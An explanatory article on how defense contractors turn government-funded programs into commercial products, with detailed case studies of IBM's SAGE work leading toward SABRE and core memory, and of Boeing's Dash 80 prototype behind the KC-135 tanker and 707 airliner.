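# Commercial spinoffs by defense contractors from government-funded programs

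## What is a commercial spinoff from a government contract, and how does it happen?

A commercial spinoff is a product that a firm sells on the open market and that draws on technology, skills, tools or money from a government-funded program. The seller may be the contractor or a start-up. For example, in the 1950s IBM built the computers for SAGE, the air defense system that watched North America for Soviet bombers, and the SABRE airline reservation system followed. In the same decade, Boeing built a jet tanker for the US Air Force alongside the 707 airliner. Financial journalists also use "spinoff" to mean a company that separates from its parent.

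Spillover is a broader term for any benefit of publicly funded research that reaches work outside the program, whether or not a product results. If an engineer at a bicycle company learns from an Air Force test report how an alloy cracks, that is a spillover. It becomes a spinoff only when the company sells a frame that uses the lesson. A spinoff can also occur with no transfer of knowledge. A firm might live on the income from a missile contract while it designs a kitchen appliance, which then benefits from the program's money but not its research. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), a statistical study of patents held by organizations that serve the military, starts from the premise that the effect of defense research on innovation depends on how far its knowledge diffuses. That premise concerns spillovers, and a study of spinoffs also has to trace how the program's money was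 used.

### How a cost-reimbursement contract pays a firm

When an agency buys trucks, it can agree on a price in advance, and the firm keeps any savings and absorbs any overruns. Nobody can sensibly price a first-of-its-kind radar that way. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government instead pays the contractor's allowable costs, meaning those its cost rules accept, and usually adds a fee. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Cost-Reimbursement Contracts* (2026), part of the US federal purchasing rules, limits these contracts to work that an agency cannot define, or estimate the cost of, well enough to set a fixed price. Each contract states an estimated total cost, which is also a ceiling that the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves.

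The bill has three parts: direct costs, indirect costs and a fee. A direct cost belongs to one contract, such as the wages of engineers who work on nothing else. An indirect cost, or overhead, doesn't belong to any single contract, such as the cost of headquarters, accounting or heating. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indirect costs* (2026), the contractor groups these costs and spreads them proportionally across all its work, including commercial work. The fee is the amount the firm may receive beyond allowable costs, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Profit* (2026).

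Suppose a firm has one government contract and one commercial product. Its overhead for the year is $20 million and its direct costs are $100 million, so its overhead rate is 20 percent.

| $ million | Government contract | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 60 | 40 |
| Overhead at 20% | 12 | 8 |
| Total cost | 72 | 48 |
| Fee, fixed at 10% of estimated cost | 7.2 | none |
| Government pays | 79.2 | nothing |

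Suppose the work proves harder than expected, and the contract's total cost reaches $80 million with the contracting officer's approval. The government pays $87.2 million. The firm loses nothing on the overrun because its fee was fixed at $7.2 million from the start. Under a fixed-price contract for $79.2 million, it would have lost $0.8 million. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a fixed-fee contract gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

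For spinoffs, overhead deserves more attention than the fee. Congress caps the fee on a contract of this type at 15 percent of estimated cost for research and development and at 10 percent for most other work, so the firm in the example could earn a fee of at most $10.8 million. Overhead directly affects the cost of the commercial product. If the contract ended and the headquarters stayed the same size, the product would have to cover all $20 million of overhead instead of $8 million.

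A contractor that expects "substantial compensating benefits" may agree to a cost-sharing contract, under which it receives no fee and recovers only an agreed part of its costs. A product it can sell elsewhere is an obvious example of such a benefit. Federal agencies may not buy commercial products on cost-reimbursement terms, so an agency that later wants to buy the spinoff must use another type of contract.

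American policy has recently turned against cost reimbursement. An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the "default and preferred method of procurement", according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*. In September the council that maintains the Regulation proposed writing that preference into its rules on contract types, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). The change may affect spinoffs less than it seems to, because the contracts most likely to yield new technology can still use cost reimbursement with senior approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) gives research and the pre-production development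 of major systems as examples of work where it remains appropriate.

### Six channels from a public program to a private product

A single product may draw on several of these channels, some of which are much harder for outsiders to trace than others.

Engineers who solve a problem on a government contract can take what they learned into commercial work, at the same firm or another, without handing over a document or signing a license. According to IBM, about 300 of its people worked full-time on SAGE at the end of 1953, and more than 7,000 had taken part in it by 1958. The movement of staff is probably the hardest channel for a government to measure or charge for.

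A firm may develop or make its product with government-owned equipment, from a single machine tool to a whole factory that a contractor runs. Governments can also provide computing power. In December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a nonprofit research laboratory with private partners. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), they plan to give it 100 million hours a year on publicly owned AI processors for five years, and they hope it will lead to start-ups.

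Contractors also choose and run some research themselves, called independent research and development (IR&D). The firm may count part of its cost as overhead and recover some of it through government contracts. If $5 million of the $20 million overhead in the example were IR&D, the government contract would cover $3 million of it, even if the firm had a commercial product in mind.

Patent rights determine who may sell an invention that comes out of a government program. A contractor that holds the patent can sell the invention and stop others from copying it, but if the government holds the patent, it can license the invention to everyone or to no one. EFAI's founders have not yet settled who will hold such rights. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the founders expect new companies to form, but that their launch statement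 contains no license terms for the laboratory's results, its models or their parameters.

Early orders lower the unit cost. Suppose a machine has a nonrecurring cost of $100 million, the one-time expense of designing it and preparing to make it, and then costs $2 million a unit to build. If the firm sells 50 to private customers, it needs $4 million from each sale to break even. If a government buys another 150 of nearly the same machine, the figure falls to $2.5 million. Workers also get faster with repetition, which lowers the cost of building each unit. The Air Force bought 732 of Boeing's KC-135 tankers, which came from the same prototype as the 707 airliner. But how much a tanker order lowers an airliner's cost depends on the parts and tooling the two share.

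The last channel is cash and credibility. A steady contract pays wages while a commercial product is still losing money, and it reassures lenders and customers that the firm can deliver. SAGE brought in 80 percent of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and IBM credits the project with establishing it as a leader in online computing and attracting interest from other agencies and industry.

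### The counterfactual test

Because a contract can lead to a commercial product through any of six channels, anyone who looks for a link between a contract and a later product will usually find one. Such a link shows that the product grew out of the contract, but not how much it depended on it. Judging that requires estimating, in each case, what the firm would have sold, and when, without the contract.

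Without the contract, the firm might never have made the product. It might have made it five years later, or made a cruder version at a higher price, in which case the contract sped up the product or improved it. Or it might have sold the same product on the same date, in which case public money only replaced private money, even if records clearly trace the product to the contract. The contract might also have delayed the product by tying up the firm's best engineers.

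Boeing's tanker and airliner show why the test is hard to apply. According to Boeing's *KC-135 marks 70 years in flight* (2026), the company spent $16 million of its own funds on the prototype behind both aircraft. That suggests the airliner needed no contract, but Boeing saw the prototype as the start of both a commercial and a military transport. A fair comparison therefore has to remove the hope of a military order as well as the order itself, and nobody observed what Boeing would have done without either. A firm's "own funds" are also hard to measure if government contracts cover part of its overhead.

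To judge whether a product would have appeared without a government contract, researchers can look at the firm's plans before it won the contract, or at what rivals without one released and when. Statistics across many firms help estimate the average effect of contracts, but they are less useful for a particular product. The people who know a case best often have a stake in it. A firm accused of living on subsidies will stress its own spending, and an agency defending its budget will stress the spinoffs. EFAI's sponsors describe its projects as too long-term for private venture capital alone and too demanding for academic laboratories. This claim about what would happen otherwise also suits them. Scholarship had not settled such claims as of 2017, when *The Diffusion of Military Technology* pointed to an absence of statistical evidence for many of the claims in its field.

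### Why a government may want spinoffs, and why it may not

The motive most closely tied to the contract is lower prices for the government. If the commercial product in the example succeeds and its direct costs grow from $40 million to $100 million while overhead stays at $20 million, the overhead rate falls from 20 to 12.5 percent. The government contract's share of overhead falls from $12 million to $7.5 million, so the agency saves $4.5 million on the same work. Real overhead tends to grow with sales, so the actual saving would be smaller, but the contract's share should still fall. Larger production runs can also cut the price of each unit the government buys. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a US research organization, gives a similar rationale for dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. It argues that commercial products and economies of scale make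 military systems more affordable, more capable and easier to obtain.

Governments also hope for a stronger industry. According to *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), the US Technology Reinvestment Project of the 1990s aimed to make weapons cheaper, through closer ties between military and commercial manufacturing, and American firms more competitive. EFAI's founders want to keep AI researchers in Europe. A successful product also brings in tax revenue, but the treasury gains only on profits and wages that would not have arisen anyway, so this motive depends more than the others on the counterfactual test.

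Secrecy works against commercial spinoffs, because an adversary can buy a product on open sale, take it apart and copy it. Governments therefore classify some work, and US officials can also issue a secrecy order, which bars a patent applicant from disclosing an invention and withholds the patent. Competitors object that contractors have an unfair advantage, because a company with no government contract must pay all of its own overhead and buy its own tools.

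The agency may worry that commercial work will distract the contractor. A firm with a promising commercial product has reason to move its best people to it, or to steer the contract work toward what it hopes to sell. Defense needs can also crowd out commercial considerations. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the Technology Reinvestment Project, argues that political pressure makes this hard to prevent.

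The government also risks paying twice, first for the development and again in the price of the product. It can recover part of its nonrecurring cost through recoupment, a charge on sales to other buyers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation provides a more modest safeguard. US contracting officers may allow extra profit to a firm that developed something useful on its own, but they must consider whether the firm already recovered that cost, directly or indirectly, from the government.

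*Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) argues that spinoff is at best a weak and expensive substitute for supporting commercial technology directly, according to a description by the book's seller, Menrva Books. This is an objection to awarding contracts to strengthen industry through spinoffs. An agency that needs a radar anyway can still welcome any spinoffs that result.

### The question for AI

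Some writers now propose that governments develop advanced AI the way they once developed air defenses, by pooling public money and hiring private firms. In this sense, a joint project is a program that several governments run together to develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A private AI company that does this work while remaining a separate firm is a contractor lab. A project-derived model is an AI model that relies on the project's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), methods, data or computing power. If a contractor lab sold such a model, it would be a spinoff. Member countries would decide separately whether to allow these sales, which under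 Forethought's draft treaty would take a two-thirds majority of voting shares. One hope for a joint project is that it would reduce racing, which means developers speeding up, or cutting safety work, for fear that a rival will get there first. Labs with the right to sell project-derived models would still compete for customers, but labs without it might decline to join or keep their best people on other work. It is therefore an open question whether the right to sell would keep contractor labs racing, or would let them gain enough from the project to be able to slow down.

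## What did IBM gain from the SAGE air defense system, and did SABRE come from it?

IBM entered the 1950s as a maker of punched-card machines and left them as the leading computer company. It worked on SAGE for most of the decade, and many writers attribute its rise to the project. IBM itself credits SAGE with SABRE, the programming language Fortran and several computers, including the System/360 family of the 1960s, but some of these links are much stronger than others. IBM did use magnetic core memory from SAGE in its commercial machines, while SABRE drew mostly on experience from the project.

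### How SAGE worked and who built it

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, tracked aircraft over North America by computer. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a regional direction center, where a computer combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators pointed at aircraft on their screens with a light gun. If an intruder appeared, the center sent fighters to meet it. The system was semi-automatic because officers still decided which weapons to use.

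SAGE's technology began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1944 the US Navy commissioned a flight simulator there, and Jay Forrester, the graduate student in charge, decided to control it with a digital computer, later known as Whirlwind. Costs rose quickly. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million for fiscal 1949, about 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's entire mathematics budget. The Navy reduced its support, and a review panel concluded in 1950 that the computer lacked a suitable mission. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Air Force, which wanted a defense against Soviet bombers, took over most of the funding. In 1951 MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to design the air defense system.

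MIT had shown the idea worked before IBM joined. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by a Lincoln engineer, lists two early demonstrations. In September 1950 the MIT group sent radar data to the Whirlwind computer over commercial telephone lines, and in April 1951 it used Whirlwind to guide a live interception.

Lincoln then needed a company that could turn a one-off laboratory machine into a reliable product. According to *Historical Narrative The 1950s* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980), a history prepared for IBM's defense in a federal antitrust case, MIT also talked to Remington Rand, RCA, Raytheon and Sylvania. It picked IBM in October 1952, mainly because it believed IBM could mass-produce a high-quality machine. The Air Force ordered two prototypes in September 1953 and production models in February 1954. IBM designed, built and maintained the computer, the AN/FSQ-7,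 and trained the Air Force to use it. Each of the 24 direction centers had two, so that one could do the work while the other kept an up-to-date copy of the data, ready to take over within seconds.

Burroughs, an office machine company, built the equipment that prepared radar data to be sent over telephone lines. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, put up the buildings. MIT wrote the first programs, and the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, refined them. RAND's programming division grew so large that in 1956 it became a separate company, the System Development Corporation (SDC).

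The first SAGE center opened in July 1958, and the full network was ready in 1963. History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing* notes that by then the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, which SAGE could not detect or intercept. The Air Force therefore got much less protection than it had paid for, but this made little difference to what IBM learned.

### What the contracts were worth

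Sources measure IBM's income from SAGE in different ways. IBM gives it as a share of its computing revenue for the early years. Mancke and colleagues use IBM's sworn answers to the court to give a share for the whole decade, which includes IBM's work on the B-52 bomber. Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1*, a programmers' magazine article, gives a total in dollars.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
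|---|---|---|
| SAGE's share of IBM's computing revenue, 1952–1955 | 80 percent | IBM |
| Share of IBM's domestic electronic data processing revenue in the 1950s from SAGE and the B-52 program together | More than half | Mancke and colleagues |
| Total that SAGE brought IBM | About $500 million | Dr. Dobb's |
| 56 computers at $30 million each | $1.68 billion | Calculated from IBM |
| IBM staff on SAGE at the peak | 7,000 to 8,000 | Mancke and colleagues |

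The two percentages are compatible. "Electronic data processing" meant computing at the time, and the military share would have shrunk over the decade as IBM leased more computers to businesses. Neither percentage covers IBM's punched-card business, so SAGE never supplied 80 percent of IBM's total revenue.

The 80 percent figure also reflects how little other computing revenue IBM had. Its first commercial electronic computer, the 701, rented for $20,000 a month, and IBM had built 19 by 1954. With all 19 on lease, they would have brought in less than $5 million a year. The $500 million from SAGE, spread evenly over the eleven years from 1952 to 1963, would have come to about $45 million a year.

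The two dollar totals are harder to reconcile because one is more than three times the other. The $30 million per computer might include buildings, programs or other firms' work, but IBM gives no breakdown. The lower figure is safer to use, though it is approximate and comes from a magazine article. None of these figures shows IBM's profit.

IBM expected the knowledge it gained from SAGE to be worth at least as much as the money. In a 1954 internal analysis, summarized by Mancke and colleagues, the manager of IBM's SAGE program and his predecessor predicted that the work would contribute directly to IBM's commercial computers, replace some research that IBM would otherwise have paid for, and give the company an economic advantage over competitors. They warned that a competitor holding the contract "might gain enough advantage to force IBM into a relatively secondary position". The two managers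 had an interest in promoting their program, but they were writing long before anyone argued about SAGE's place in history.

IBM's executives worried about taking key engineers off the 701 and two other new computers for SAGE, and about what would happen to a purpose-built factory if the Air Force canceled midway. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., still agreed to build a factory on a handshake from Forrester, before he had a production contract, because he knew that winning one would bring government money for mass production.

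### Core memory, from Whirlwind to the IBM 704

Some early computers stored the data they were working on as sound pulses in tubes of mercury, which was slow, and others used cathode ray tubes, which were unreliable. A magnetic core is a tiny ring that stores a 1 or a 0, depending on the direction in which it is magnetized. Wires run through a grid of these rings, so the computer can reach any of them directly.

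Forrester started working on cores in 1949, when An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at RCA were exploring similar ideas. Flamm considers Forrester's concept technically superior. Forrester's group built a separate computer to test the memory, and in August 1953 it wired the first bank of cores into Whirlwind.

MIT and IBM then developed core memory for the AN/FSQ-7 together. IBM contributed mainly to manufacturing. It found ways to make millions of cores with uniform electrical properties and built devices that partly automated the threading and testing. The SAGE computer's main memory held 8,192 words of 32 bits, or about 262,000 bits.

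IBM announced the 704, a computer for scientists and engineers, in May 1954, three months after it won the SAGE production contract. The 704 ran two to three times as fast as the 701 and eventually offered about a million bits of core memory. The 705, for business users, followed in October. IBM delivered the first 704 in 1955 and the first 705 in 1956. It made all the cores for both machines. Alan Perlis, a computer scientist who testified in the antitrust case, said that the aircraft and oil industries and some chemical firms came into computing through the 704. Almost every computer used core memory until semiconductor chips replaced it in the 1970s.

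IBM received patents for some of its SAGE work, but it could not use them to shut out rivals because a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its patents at reasonable royalties. Its lead came more from knowing how to make magnetic memory cores cheaply and in quantity.

IBM would probably have adopted core memory without SAGE, because it had its own commercial core program at the time and researchers elsewhere were working on the same idea. RCA, which had lost the SAGE computer contract, delivered a computer with some core memory in 1956, a year after the first 704, but it never had as much core memory as the 704 eventually offered. Rajchman had written in 1953 that going from tens of thousands of bits to a million would take great innovations in construction techniques, and the SAGE contract paid IBM to work on that problem. The contract most likely gave IBM a large, affordable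 core memory earlier than it would otherwise have had one. How much earlier is unclear, since RCA is only one rival to compare with.

IBM's claims for some other products are weaker. It lists tape storage among the products that SAGE made possible, but it had started an experimental computer with magnetic tape in 1949, three years before it joined the project. SAGE contributed to Fortran through the 704, the computer for which John Backus of IBM developed the language, but Fortran's purpose was to help scientists and engineers write their own programs. The link to the System/360 is mainly financial. Dr. Dobb's suggests only that IBM might have lacked the money, or perhaps the know-how, to develop it without SAGE.

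### How SABRE came about

American Airlines began automating its reservations before SAGE existed. According to AirlineGeeks' *Airline Reservations Systems* (2016), the airline tried an electromechanical system, the Reservisor, in 1946 and introduced an improved version in 1952 that could store up to 1,000 flights. It still couldn't track passenger information by machine, so agents wrote each customer's details on a card and filed it in a slot around a large revolving tray. An average reservation took 90 minutes to process.

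In 1953 C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, happened to sit next to R. Blair Smith, an IBM salesman, on a cross-country flight. According to IBM's *Sabre*, C. R. Smith complained about the airline's reservations problem, and the salesman said he was about to study a computer that might record a passenger's name, itinerary and phone number and the number of empty seats. C. R. Smith invited the salesman to visit the airline's reservation center at LaGuardia Airport and send him a recommendation, and Watson told the salesman to go.

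Several years of study followed. IBM and American formalized their collaboration in 1957, according to the aviation magazine Airways, and a proposal for the program came in March 1959, according to *Experiences with an Airline Reservation System Using TPF*. IBM says C. R. Smith committed roughly $40 million to the joint research and development, while *Experiences* puts the reported cost of the system at $30 million. The money for SABRE itself came from a commercial project, not the Air Force.

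The first SABRE system ran on two IBM 7090 computers in Briarcliff Manor, New York, with 1,500 terminals across the United States and Canada, according to Sabre, the company that grew out of it. To check a flight, an agent put a card for the route into a desk console and pressed buttons for the date and the number of travelers. The console sent the request to New York over more than 10,400 miles of telephone lines. *Experiences* dates the system's start to 1962, but History of Information's *American Airlines Develops SABRE, the First Online Reservation System* gives 1964. By the mid-1960s it handled 7,500 reservations an hour and processed each one in seconds. Other airlines then installed similar systems, often as IBM customers, starting with Delta.

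### What SABRE took from SAGE

SAGE's influence on SABRE is clearest in the overall design. Both were real-time systems, which had to respond to events as they happened, and both linked distant operators to a central computer by telephone. Blair Smith later recalled that SAGE "was the only precedent we had". SAGE also paired each computer with a spare to keep the service running, a method that commercial real-time systems often copied.

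People also moved from military to commercial computing. Cuthbert Hurd, a senior IBM computer executive, testified that the several thousand engineers, programmers and maintenance staff IBM hired for SAGE went on to work on many of its later computers. Perry Crawford, a friend and adviser of Forrester's who had worked for the Navy, joined IBM's product planning group in 1952 and saw early on that SAGE's technology would suit airline reservations. SAGE probably also gave IBM the confidence to promise an airline a nationwide system. SABRE's name, Semi-Automated Business Research Environment, echoes SAGE's.

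SABRE and SAGE used mostly different equipment. SAGE's AN/FSQ-7 was a 250-ton military computer, while SABRE's 7090 came from IBM's commercial line. The 7090 was a successor to the 704, so SAGE contributed to it indirectly through core memory. SABRE kept its records on magnetic disks, which could quickly find one record among millions of characters. IBM had introduced disk drives in 1956 on a business computer, the 305 RAMAC, whereas SAGE relied on magnetic drums and tape for bulk storage. SABRE also needed new programs, because SAGE's software, which IBM hadn't written, tracked aircraft and was of no use for keeping seat inventories and passenger records.

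The best evidence that airlines could have computerized without SAGE comes from IBM's competitors. In *A 1958 Univac Airline Reservation System*, Greenspun (2021) describes a 1958 paper on a reservation system already running on a Univac, a computer made by Remington Rand's successor company. The system had worked 99.7 percent of the time in its first six weeks, and its designers expected a later version to serve 1,200 agents at once. By the late 1950s, TWA and other airlines used a system from the firm Teleregister, according to the Computer History Museum's *Mainframes in Daily Life*. The museum also says, in *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system*, that SABRE was not the first such system.

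SABRE did more than count seats. Mancke and colleagues call it the first successful system to record airline passengers by name, the problem C. R. Smith had raised in 1953. SAGE may well have helped IBM solve that problem sooner or more reliably, but it didn't create the demand or provide a finished solution. The eleven years between the conversation on the plane and full operation in 1964 suggest that SAGE contained no product ready to adapt. SABRE is a spinoff by the definition used here, since it drew on skills from a government program, but a reservation system of some kind would almost certainly have existed without that program.

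### Would IBM have led the industry anyway?

IBM already had the customers, with about 90 percent of the office machinery market around 1950, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. In *Computing the American Way*, the historian Thomas Haigh calls the office machinery industry by far the most important antecedent of the computer industry. Many businesses in the early 1950s didn't know what a computer was for. IBM could send a salesman they already dealt with, train their staff, and offer a short-term lease that let them return the machine if it disappointed them. IBM developed the 650, a small computer that sold more than a thousand units, in a laboratory that had long built its punched-card equipment.

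Mancke and colleagues attribute IBM's success up to the early 1960s to its management, marketing, innovation and early commitment to computers, and do not list SAGE. They were writing for IBM, which was accused of monopoly and stood to benefit if its success looked like the result of skill. IBM's present-day history of SAGE has the opposite bias, because the company looks good if it built modern computing while defending the country. SAGE's real importance to IBM probably lies between these two accounts, but the 1954 analysis shows that IBM's managers expected it to matter a great deal.

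Other military work complicates the comparison. IBM developed the 701, then called the Defense Calculator, during the Korean War, after Watson found enough government demand to justify about twenty machines. Ralph Palmer, the engineer who built up IBM's electronics group, had worked on codebreaking machinery for the Navy. The 701's logical design followed a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that the armed services had largely paid for. Even the 650 went ahead partly because IBM's Washington office promised to sell fifty to government users. Without SAGE, IBM would still have had a good deal of military money and knowledge. Its rivals would have had them too, so it is hard to find a comparison firm that lacked them.

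MIT chose IBM because it could already mass-produce complicated machines, which would have helped IBM in the commercial market even if another company had won the contract. Some of IBM's apparent gain from SAGE therefore came from an ability it had before the project.

SAGE probably gave IBM an earlier and wider lead in large computers. Given its customers and sales force, IBM would probably have entered computing and succeeded without SAGE. This judgment is less certain because of a possibility raised in the 1954 analysis, that Remington Rand could have won the contract instead. IBM would then have lost the contract's benefits and faced a stronger rival that already had a popular computer on the market.

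The experience of the other SAGE contractors suggests that the contract was worth most to a firm that already had something to sell. Burroughs's first solid commercial success in computers was a machine it acquired in 1956, when it bought another company's computer division. AT&T, which already ran a telephone network, did better. It took on SAGE's modems, the devices that let computers exchange data over telephone lines, after IBM decided not to make them. IBM's SAGE manager thought that AT&T "benefited tremendously" from the work.

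SDC had perhaps the most valuable skills of all but the least to sell. By the mid-1950s its 700 programmers outnumbered all rival staffs combined, according to Baum (1981), in *The System Builders*, a history by a longtime employee that SDC published itself. The company trained thousands of the country's first programmers, a large spillover because many of them presumably went on to work elsewhere. But the Air Force had sponsored SDC as a nonprofit to write software for air defense, and SDC had no commercial product line or sales force like IBM's. It became a profit-making company only in 1969. George Mueller, its president from the early 1970s, said that for most of its history SDC had been unable to take full advantage of the software it invented. Its first volume-produced product was an electronic filing system for offices, in which he made a major investment in 1978.

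## Did the Air Force's tanker pay for the Boeing 707?

Unlike IBM, which had a government contract before it had a commercial product, Boeing built a jet prototype, the Model 367-80 or "Dash 80", before anyone had ordered an aircraft based on it. The Air Force then bought the KC-135, a tanker that refuels bombers in flight, and the airlines bought the 707. Boeing says it paid for the prototype with $16 million of its own money, which is largely true. But Boeing had earned nearly all its money from military work, and the prototype was a small part of what the 707 cost. The tanker probably helped the 707 most once Boeing was building both aircraft.

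### How the prototype became a tanker and then an airliner

Boeing's president, William Allen, began thinking seriously about a jet airliner around 1947. According to the Fortune article *The selling of the 707* (Vella, 1957), Boeing showed Pan American a design in August 1949 but decided not to build a jet that would serve mainly one airline. It had made that mistake in 1933, when it promised the first 60 of its Model 247 airliners to United, and United's rivals turned to Douglas Aircraft instead. The other major airlines showed no enthusiasm for the jet. A flying prototype might have persuaded them, but it would have cost about $15 million, and Boeing's earnings from 1946 to 1949 averaged less than $1.4 million a year. A senior Boeing executive and others in the industry wanted the federal government to pay for a prototype, but a bill to do so died in Congress.

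The Korean War brought Boeing large bomber orders, and the bombers needed a jet tanker. Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, was switching to jets that had to refuel on the way to the Soviet Union. Its KC-97 tankers had propellers, so a jet bomber had to slow down and descend to meet one, then burn fuel climbing back up. Boeing asked several times for a contract to build a jet tanker, but Congress had not given the Air Force money for one. In May 1952 Allen persuaded his board to commit $15 million, later raised to $16 million, to a single prototype for both a tanker and an airliner, according to Air & Space's *Dash 80*.

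SAC asked for 200 jet tankers in November 1953, according to Marcell's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*, an account from an Air Force history office. The Air Force agreed in May 1954 and invited designs. Boeing's Dash 80 first flew on July 15, during the contest, when Douglas and Lockheed had only drawings. The Air Force ordered 29 Boeing tankers as a stopgap before it had picked a winner. That autumn its evaluators found that Lockheed's design met the specifications best, but Lockheed would have needed years to put it into production, and SAC didn't want to train crews and stock parts for two kinds of tanker. The Air Force therefore chose Boeing's, and Lockheed's was never built. The stopgap order grew to 88, then 118, then 157, according to Wallwork's *Development of the modern air refueling aircraft*, and the Air Force eventually bought 732 tankers under the stopgap label.

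Boeing still needed the Air Force's permission to sell an airliner based on the same prototype. It got permission in 1955, according to the magazine Plane & Pilot. Pan American ordered 20 of the airliners that October, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Seven Oh Seven*. The first KC-135 flew on August 31, 1956. The first production 707 flew on December 20, 1957, and passenger service began on October 26, 1958, according to Goebel's web history *Boeing 707* (2023). Boeing had built 100 of the airliners by the end of 1959.

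### How private was the $16 million?

The best evidence on this comes from a dispute over Boeing's 1952 profits. The government could then "renegotiate" defense contracts to take back profits it considered excessive, and Boeing challenged its decision in the US Tax Court. In *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board*, Judge Withey (1962) found that Boeing spent $1,734,302 on the prototype in 1952 and that neither the Air Force nor any airline paid any of it. Engineering and development made up 83 percent of the spending, and tooling and production made up the rest.

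Boeing had tried to count this spending as a cost of its military business. It put the prototype in with its other development work and divided the total between military and commercial business by hours of direct labor. Since nearly all its labor was military, this method assigned $1,731,283, or 99.8 percent, to the military side. The higher cost would have reduced Boeing's military profit, and so the amount the government could take back. Withey refused to allow it because he considered a prototype a lasting asset, like a wind tunnel. He valued this one at no less than $4 million, with a useful life of 25 years. Boeing went on using the Dash 80 as a test aircraft until 1970.

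The ruling covers only 1952, when Boeing spent about a ninth of the $16 million. Boeing could still have recovered some of its 1953 and 1954 spending through overhead, as contractors do with IR&D. But Withey's reasoning would have applied to those years too, so any recovery was probably small.

Boeing did get help through its taxes. It had treated three earlier prototypes as assets, whose cost a firm deducts from its taxable income gradually, but in July 1952 the tax authorities let it deduct the Dash 80's costs immediately. If Boeing paid 60 percent tax on its last dollar of profit, deducting the year's spending of $1.73 million would have cut its tax bill by $1.04 million, so the spending would have reduced its after-tax profit by only $0.69 million. Boeing would have received most of this benefit eventually, so the real gain was in getting it sooner. The timing may have mattered more than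 usual because the United States was levying an extra tax on wartime profits. McDonnell Aircraft paid that tax for its fiscal years 1952 to 1954, according to Regan, in *McDonnell Aircraft Corporation v. United States*. If Boeing was liable for it too, a deduction in those years was worth more than the same deduction later.

To get this treatment, Boeing told the tax authorities that it might never find a buyer for the aircraft. Withey thought the risk was smaller. He found that Boeing's managers had been confident enough of an eventual tanker contract, and of a market for jet airliners, to go ahead without an order for either. They had also told their staff to put the military version first wherever the two versions' needs conflicted. The $16 million was private money, but Boeing spent it partly because it expected the government to buy tankers.

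Most of the money had also come from the government. About 99 percent of Boeing's production through 1952 was for the military. Withey put Boeing's military profits for 1952 at $56.7 million and ordered the company to give up $13 million of that as excessive. The remaining $43.7 million, before tax, was more than twice the entire cost of the prototype.

These figures also cast doubt on the popular story that Allen "bet the company". Boeing has described the $16 million as nearly all the profit it had made since the Second World War and, in *First Flight of the Dash 80*, as two-thirds of it. But the aviation website AirlineRatings reports that Boeing made a net profit of $14 million that year and had $1.6 billion of unfilled orders. If the prototype had failed, Boeing would have lost several years of savings, but its bomber orders would probably have kept it in business.

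### Whose factory, whose tools and how much of the aircraft?

The government owned most of the factory space where Boeing built military aircraft. At Wichita, where Boeing made the B-47 jet bomber, the government's plant and equipment averaged $34.9 million in 1952, compared with $2.4 million for Boeing's. Boeing used government facilities free for military work but had to pay for any commercial use. It built the Dash 80 in a walled-off part of the government's plant at Renton, near Seattle, and paid rent for the space.

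Boeing also assembled both the KC-135 and the 707 at Renton, and the same rule presumably applied to the 707. In 1957 Boeing still owned only 30 percent of its floor space and leased much of the rest from the government. The rent compensated the government for the use of its buildings, but Boeing still had an advantage over a firm that had to build its own, because it didn't have to raise the money for a new factory before it knew whether airlines would buy the aircraft. "We have sufficient facilities," Allen told Fortune in explaining why Boeing was back in the airliner business to stay.

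Some machines can make parts for any aircraft, but "special tooling", such as the jigs that hold a particular wing in place during assembly, is made for one model. Under Boeing's B-47 contracts, the government paid for the special tooling and also paid Boeing a profit on it. If it paid for the tanker's tooling on similar terms, that tooling would have been valuable for the 707 wherever the two aircraft had the same parts.

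The Air Force's permission in 1955 therefore probably concerned more than the right to sell an airliner. A contractor generally needs the government's consent to use government-owned tools on private work. The Air Force also wanted its tankers quickly, so it had reason to ask whether building airliners would delay them. According to Boeing's archive caption *Wing Manufacturing Line for KC-135 and 707*, airlines began to order the 707 only after the Air Force agreed.

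The caption's title suggests that one production line made wings for both the tanker and the 707. Both aircraft also inherited the Dash 80's general layout, with swept wings and four engines in separate pods. The first 707s used a civil version of the J57, so the airliner also benefited from a jet engine that the armed forces were already buying.

The 707's fuselage differed from the tanker's. The Dash 80's fuselage was 132 inches wide, enough for four seats across. Airlines said they wanted five, so Boeing widened it to 144 inches, and the KC-135 kept that width. Douglas then announced the DC-8, with a 147-inch fuselage and six seats across, and Boeing widened the 707 to 148 inches. Even four more inches required new frames, floor beams and curved panels, and the tools to make them, so the tanker's fuselage tooling would have been of limited use for the airliner.

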